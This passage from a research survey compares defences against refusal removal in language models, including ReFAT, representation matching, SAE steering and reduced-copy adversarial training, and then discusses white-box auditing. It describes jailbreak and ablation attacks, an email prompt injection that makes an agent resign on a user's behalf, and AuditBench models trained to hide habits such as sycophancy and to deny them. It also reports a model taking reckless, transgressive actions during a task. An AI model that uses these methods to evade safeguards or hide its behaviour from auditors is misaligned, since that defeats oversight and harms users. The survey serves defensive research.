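Merchan and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a different kind of training could make refusal harder to remove. Their method, representation matching, penalises the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts:

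$$\mathcal L_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}}^{(l)} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}^{(l)}\big\rVert_1$$

This training is meant to shrink the refusal direction itself. It was combined with distillation, here a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities, which was meant to keep the model refusing the right requests.

Their attack removes one direction, computes a new one from the edited model, removes that too, and continues for up to 20 directions. With $\hat d_1,\dots,\hat d_K$ as the directions found so far, all at right angles to one another, the attack replaces each activation with

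$$h' = h - \sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat d_k\cdot h)\,\hat d_k$$

The last column below shows how many directions the attack needs to bring refusals of harmful prompts clearly below 30% when it takes candidate directions only from the first 80% of layers.

| Training of Llama-3.2-1B | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 7.8% | 4 |
| Distillation alone | 97.8% | 3.6% | 5 |
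| Matching and distillation | 95.2% | 3.6% | 11 |
| ReFAT, one pass through the data | 100.0% | 23.8% | 9 |
| ReFAT, three passes | 100.0% | 21.2% | 12 |

Matching looks like the best compromise here, but its advantage disappeared when the attack could take directions from any layer. The attack then needed only three directions, and it took the second and third from late layers that the first test had excluded. In the same test, the untouched model's measured rate first dipped below 30% after two directions but never stayed clearly below that level. The worry was therefore justified for matching, because refusal appears to have moved to layers that the first attack didn't cover.

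Merchan and colleagues did not run the all-layer attack on ReFAT, but their other results suggest that ReFAT spreads refusal over several directions rather than moving it to one new place. On a second set of harmful prompts, removing one direction cut the untouched model's refusals from 90.0% to 32.0%, but ReFAT's only from 98.0% to 96.2%. With four directions removed, the untouched model refused 12.2% of the prompts and ReFAT refused 39.2%. With 16 removed, the rates were 4.4% and 5.6%. Spreading refusal out is weak protection against ablation, because someone who has the weights can easily find each extra direction.

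A second attack used gradients to choose the directions. With four directions, the untouched model still refused 31.2% of harmful prompts, the matched model 22.2% and the ReFAT model 53.0%. ReFAT's higher rate may only mean that the attack suited it badly. With eight directions, the gradient attack left ReFAT refusing 40.8% of prompts, while the simpler repeated removal brought it below 30%. The gradient attack minimised the chance that the reply begins with "I", as this model's stock refusals do. That target would miss refusals that open with a friendly phrase and decline afterwards, as ReFAT models do in Yu and colleagues' examples.

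Adding distillation to ReFAT solved the over-refusal problem in the smaller experiment. The model refused 97.0% of harmful prompts and 1.6% of harmless ones, and it still refused 77.6% of the harmful ones with one direction removed. But its MMLU score fell from 45.9% to 42.2%. All these results come from one training run per method. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, matching did worse than no training.

Other work finds that training affects how concentrated refusal is within a model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that LAT concentrates refusal in two main components, which made the models more vulnerable to ablation with their own refusal direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal Geometry Reflects Refusal Training*, varied the opening words of the refusals in the training data. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by up to 55 percentage points with eight openings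 and 37.5 with 16. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that ReFAT only hardens the existing refusal mechanism. Its alternative repeatedly finds a new refusal direction and trains the model to refuse even when all the directions found so far are removed.

### A cheaper search inside the model

ReFAT saves computation by assuming that the refusal direction is the right target. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps LAT's search, which can find any harmful perturbation, but runs it on a reduced copy of the model. The method then applies the perturbation to the full model and trains only a small added component to correct for it.

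The copy leaves out a quarter of the neurons in the MLP layers. To choose them, He and colleagues score each neuron by its activation $a_j$ times the gradient of the loss with respect to it:

$$s_j = \sum\Big|\,a_j\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial a_j}\Big|$$

A neuron scores highly only if it is active and changing it would affect the loss. On a 1.4-billion-parameter model that classifies film reviews, GCG succeeded 26% of the time after training with a search on the full model, and 33% after training with a search on the reduced copy. With a copy that had the same number of neurons removed at random, GCG succeeded 95% of the time.

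They also tried keeping the neurons whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and GCG succeeded 97% of the time. The refusal direction comes from a similar difference in averages. The task was different, and the method selected individual neurons rather than a direction, but this is another case where a signal that separates two groups was a poor guide to what an attack exploits.

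Across three models, the complete method used 29.6% less computation per step than LAT. It was less robust than LAT on film reviews, where GCG succeeded 15% to 33% of the time, compared with 2% to 14% for LAT and at least 97% with no defence. It did better than LAT on spam detection, where the attack succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 29% for LAT. All the models were classifiers, so the results don't show whether the method would protect a chat model's refusals.

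### Restoring what a jailbreak suppresses

Assogba and colleagues use SAE features to defend a model without changing its weights. They take a harmful request with and without a jailbreak template around it, and compare the SAE features at the words of the request itself. They keep the features that shift consistently across many such pairs. When the model runs, they add the average shift back:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(m\odot\Delta)$$

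Here $z$ is the list of features, $\Delta$ is the average shift from the jailbreak version back to the plain request, $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that selects which features to edit, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. Because the decoder is linear apart from a constant, the edit adds one fixed steering vector to the activation, and the SAE serves to choose that vector.

The selected features give some support to Yu and colleagues' account of how attacks work. On Llama-3.1-8B, all of the top 25 were weaker in the jailbreak version than in the plain request, with only six still active. Jailbreaks therefore seem to suppress features that the plain request activates. The meaning of those features is unclear, since their automatic labels include musicians and healthy drinks.

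Assogba and colleagues selected SAE features using five templates, then tested the defence on 12 non-adaptive attacks and on PAIR. The table gives safety scores under PAIR, where 100 means no harmful content. Each limit is the largest drop, in percentage points, allowed in any of three measures of usefulness (knowledge, instruction following and fluency). "Ordinary steering" uses the average shift in the raw activations instead of the selected features.

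| Model | No defence | SAE steering, limit 10 | SAE steering, limit 25 | Ordinary steering, limit 25 | Filter on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.0 | 29.6 | 67.5 | 48.4 | 39.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.4 | 25.2 | 34.1 | 22.4 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 | 18.3 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3 | 36.4 | 62.9 | 27.5 | 39.4 |

SAE steering beat ordinary steering on every model, but large gains in safety came with a substantial loss of usefulness. With the limit at 10 points, OpenAI's moderation filter did better on all four models. Assogba and colleagues assumed that the filter does not reduce usefulness, but it would if it blocked any harmless prompts.

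Training can also be a better choice than SAE steering. Against the 12 other attacks, LAT gave Qwen a safety score of 79.5 and lowered its average usefulness by 1.7 points. SAE steering with a limit of 10 gave it a score of 70.4 and lowered usefulness by 5.3 points. On Llama, LAT scored 99.8 but cut usefulness by more than half. In a separate test of over-refusal, SAE steering reduced compliance with harmless requests more slowly than it reduced instruction following.

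This method's feature selection may not suit suffix attacks. A suffix can't change the activations at the request's earlier words, so comparing activations there would reveal no shift. The steering vector might still help against suffix attacks, but Assogba and colleagues did not test it on them.

### Attacks missing from the tests

| Defence | Attacks tested | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|
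| ReFAT | GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, handwritten templates, ablation | Searches guided by refusal directions, probes or SAE features |
| Representation matching | Ablation | All adversarial prompts, fine-tuning |
| Reduced-copy training | GCG and random tokens, on classifiers | PAIR, attacks on chat refusals |
| SAE steering | Templates, automatic rewrites, PAIR | GCG, AutoDAN and other white-box searches |

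*INSEP* (2026), a later defence against ablation, includes ReFAT as a baseline and adds prefilling to the tests, but it too leaves out prompt searches.

ReFAT has not been tested against representation-guided search. This is an important omission because an attacker with the weights could compute a new refusal direction from the hardened model and search for prompts that suppress it. The hardened model probably still contains the signal needed for such a search. In every model that Merchan and colleagues trained, including the ReFAT versions, a linear probe could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones with about 99% accuracy. But the reversed searches of Collu and colleagues showed that an accurate probe may not guide a search well, so only running the attack would show whether it works.

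## What white-box access is worth to a defender

A developer who trains a model with ReFAT has the weights, so before release they can search for prompts that suppress its new refusal direction instead of waiting for an attacker to do it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) makes a broader version of this argument about Atlas, a browser whose agent reads web pages and acts on them for the user. OpenAI hopes to stay ahead of outside attackers through white-box access to its models, knowledge of its own defences and large amounts of computation.

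Applied to searches that read activations, the argument has three premises:

1. The defender has at least as much access to the model as any attacker.
2. Access to the model's internals makes failures cheaper to find.
3. The defender can fix the failures it finds.

### Closed models and downloadable ones

A developer always has at least as much access to its model as an attacker does, but the difference depends on how it releases the model. If the model is closed, outsiders can only work from its replies or try prompts found on another model, which may not transfer. Only the developer can read the activations, so only the developer gets any advantage they give. The developer can also update the model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did for Atlas after its automated search found a new class of attacks.

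If the weights are downloadable, attackers can compute the same refusal direction and run the same search. They can also skip the search and change the model itself, by erasing the refusal direction or by fine-tuning. In Cakar and colleagues' Llama-2 experiment, erasing the refusal direction worked far better than any suffix. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B forget hazardous biology. For every method that left the model useful, at most 16 steps of fine-tuning restored more than 30 percentage points of accuracy on biology questions.

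The developer of an open model can find and fix failures only until release, because later fixes don't reach copies that people have already downloaded. Attackers can keep searching afterwards. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering, and that the best open models trail closed ones by only several months.

Adversarial prompts still matter for open models when a company runs one behind its own chat window. Users can't edit the company's copy, but they can download the same weights, use them to find an adversarial prompt, and send it to the company's copy. The prompt doesn't have to transfer to a different model. The attacker therefore has white-box access even though the company offers the model only as a black box.

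Some closed models fall between these cases because their providers let customers fine-tune them. Che and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5.

### Whether access makes failures cheaper to find

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. Gradients make attacks on image models much more effective, and many black-box attacks use many queries to estimate a gradient that someone with the weights could compute directly. They acknowledge that gradients help less with text and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. TAP later beat GCG when it used GPT-5 as its attacker model, which supports that caution.

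Che and colleagues provide evidence for a different benefit of access, which is estimating how bad an undiscovered prompt attack could be. A search over prompts gives only a lower bound, because a better prompt may exist. Tampering can change the model in ways that no prompt can, so it might give an upper bound. If $A$ is the accuracy on biology questions that an attack achieves, then

$$A_{\text{best prompt found}} \;\le\; A_{\text{worst possible prompt}} \;\overset{?}{\le}\; A_{\text{tampering}}$$

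One forgetting method lowered the model's accuracy from 70% to 26%. The best prompt attack raised it to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 versions of the model. Fine-tuning also did at least as well as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, on 60 of the 65.

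These counts compare tampering with prompts people had found, so they don't settle the inequality with the question mark. For a downloadable model, the 66% directly measures the risk. For a closed model, it shows that the model still has the knowledge, but not that any prompt can elicit it, and it doesn't give the developer a prompt to train against. The evidence on refusal is weaker, since Che and colleagues tested only nine models and found no reliable correlation between tampering and their main prompt attacks.

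Reading activations has a weaker record than editing the model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden habits, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and to deny them. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit. Using an ordinary chat interface, the investigator guessed correctly at least once in 35.5% of runs.

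The most useful addition was text completion, which gives the model raw text to continue, without a chat template. Success rose to 58.0% when another model wrote a varied set of inputs for this tool, but didn't improve when the investigator had to write its own.

White-box tools, including SAEs and steering vectors, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. In their best case, SAEs helped the investigator identify a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. But two of the black-box tools led to the right answer in 15 of 16 runs.

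The investigator was part of the problem. One model tended to write code that passed only the given tests. Its SAE features pointed to the format of programming-contest problems, but the investigator kept asking general coding questions. A more capable investigator might have acted on this clue. The task also differs from a jailbreak search, where the searcher already knows what reply to look for.

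The black-box tools in AuditBench also gave the investigator more access than a chat window does, because ordinary users usually can't remove the template or write the start of the model's reply. A developer can therefore have an advantage over outsiders without reading the model's activations.

Black-box tools can also fail completely. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) studies models trained to favour one party, called the principal, under a narrow condition. Five black-box techniques detected nothing unless the auditor knew who the principal was, and knowing only the condition wasn't enough. This is a good reason to look for other methods, but it isn't evidence that reading activations would have worked.

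### Fixing what a search finds

The clearest evidence that developers can fix failures comes from OpenAI. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of prompt injections called "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which could succeed 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, such attacks succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6, which the company trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The two models differ in other ways too, so this training may not explain the whole drop.

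GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or one in 2,000. But a defender has to stop every attack, and at that rate an attacker who made 2,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and a provider may notice someone making thousands of them.

A simple model shows how much of the problem a defender has to fix. Suppose a model has 1,000 distinct failures, the defender fixes a share $d$ of them, and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each one that remains. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is

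$$1 - 0.99^{\,1000(1-d)}$$

If the defender fixes nothing, the attacker is almost certain to succeed. Fixing 90% of the failures lowers the chance to 63%, and fixing 99% lowers it to about 10%.

If 900 of the failures work by suppressing the refusal direction and the other 100 don't, a perfect search along that direction would find only the 900, leaving the attacker with a 63% chance of success. More computation wouldn't help unless the defender searched in some other way.

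### What a known direction leaves out

The share of refusal failures that don't involve the known refusal direction may be small. All four kinds of attack that Yu and colleagues studied shifted activations against that direction, although people already knew about those attacks.

Prompt injection is a harder case. In OpenAI's demonstration, an email in the user's inbox contains hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. The user later asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, and the agent reads the email and resigns on the user's behalf. A request to send a resignation letter isn't harmful in the usual sense, so a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests would probably miss the attack. A defender would have to think of a different direction, perhaps one that separates the user's instructions from instructions in other people's text.

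OpenAI's attacker works from the target's behaviour and needs no such direction. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming (attacks by people hired to find weaknesses) or in outside reports. AuditBench includes a similar case, in which a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the white-box tools helped the investigator discover this. The investigator succeeded in 29 of 32 runs with a tool that made the model write the user's messages, because the imagined users often said they worked at Anthropic. Casper and colleagues favour white-box access but also recommend both kinds of attack, because the two kinds find different failures.

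Using a probe to guide the search also means that the probe can no longer serve as an independent check on the results. Suppose a search tries 10,000 wordings of a request, and only 20 of them would get past refusal. The probe recognises all 20 but also wrongly passes 1% of the others, about 100. The search returns all 120 wordings with good scores, including the probe's mistakes, so only one in six works even though the probe is 99% accurate on the full set.

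A defender can deal with this by judging the replies or by using a second probe that is kept out of the search. The second probe has to make different mistakes from the first, which may be hard to achieve. In the small models that Winninger and colleagues studied, refusal directions from the later layers were almost identical.

A search that raises a feature's activation through a shortcut can still be useful because, as Graham and colleagues point out, the shortcut may reveal what the feature really responds to. A developer who relies on a probe to monitor a deployed model would want to find inputs that exploit such shortcuts before an attacker does.

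### How much access auditors need

Outside auditors usually have less access than the developer, so researchers disagree about how much they should get. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. Through a chat window, the auditor can only collect examples, but with access to the model's activations, they can also test whether a classifier can identify the user's politics from them. If it can't, the model is less likely to be tailoring its answers, although a simple classifier might miss information that the model stores in a complicated form.

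*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests show how the system behaves, apply unchanged to any kind of model, and avoid the risks of deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since the minimum may not be enough. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more access.

Later evidence suggests that the value of white-box access depends on how the auditor uses it. The term covers both reading a model's activations and changing the model. Experiments by Che and colleagues support letting auditors fine-tune a model, because fine-tuning revealed knowledge that the tested prompts didn't. AuditBench provides much less support for giving auditors interpretability tools, at least when the investigator is about as capable as the one tested.

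Access also carries risks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders could use token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and activations and gradients to reconstruct parts of it. Casper and colleagues propose an interface that runs an auditor's tests on the developer's servers without releasing the weights. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, much as nuclear inspectors work on site.

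Some representation-guided searches would work well with such an interface. Mechanistic AutoDAN and LatentBreak use no gradients and need only one number for each candidate prompt, either a probe score or a distance. If the developer fitted the probe to the auditor's labelled prompts, the auditor could run the search without seeing any activations. SSR would need more access because it uses gradients to propose tokens.

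Rules so far don't specify how much access evaluators should get. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. The EU code does suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

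### What developers and evaluators have published

Developers have published little about using activations to search for adversarial prompts. OpenAI's attacker for Atlas uses privileged access to text rather than activations. It sends a draft attack to a simulator, receives the target's full reasoning and actions, and revises the attack before submitting it. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to users and says that seeing it gives its attacker an advantage. It hasn't published a comparison of the attacker with and without the reasoning, which would measure that advantage.

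GPT-Red also relies mainly on what the target returns. In one test, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and practised on a simulated version whose actions it could watch. It then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. An outsider who could build a good enough simulation might be able to do the same.

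Anthropic has published more about model internals, but mostly to check behaviour. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning, and an analysis of the internal representations behind destructive actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of this work, reports that the researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and lists features with labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

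The same system card describes suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test. This comes closest to red-teaming with model internals, but it edits activations rather than searching for adversarial text. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to complete a user's task while internally representing them as transgressive.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts the white-box analyses in a section on how far to trust the alignment assessment, separate from the tests of whether people can get past the safeguards. This separation keeps the internal evidence independent of the attacks. If Anthropic used the same internal features to guide a search for adversarial prompts, it would need other evidence to check the prompts it found.

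Outside evaluators have less opportunity to do this kind of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that their access is often limited to a black-box interface and depends on the developer's discretion. Anthropic gives some evaluators versions of a model without harmlessness training, which can show what the model can do but not how well its refusals resist attack. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic also declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release.
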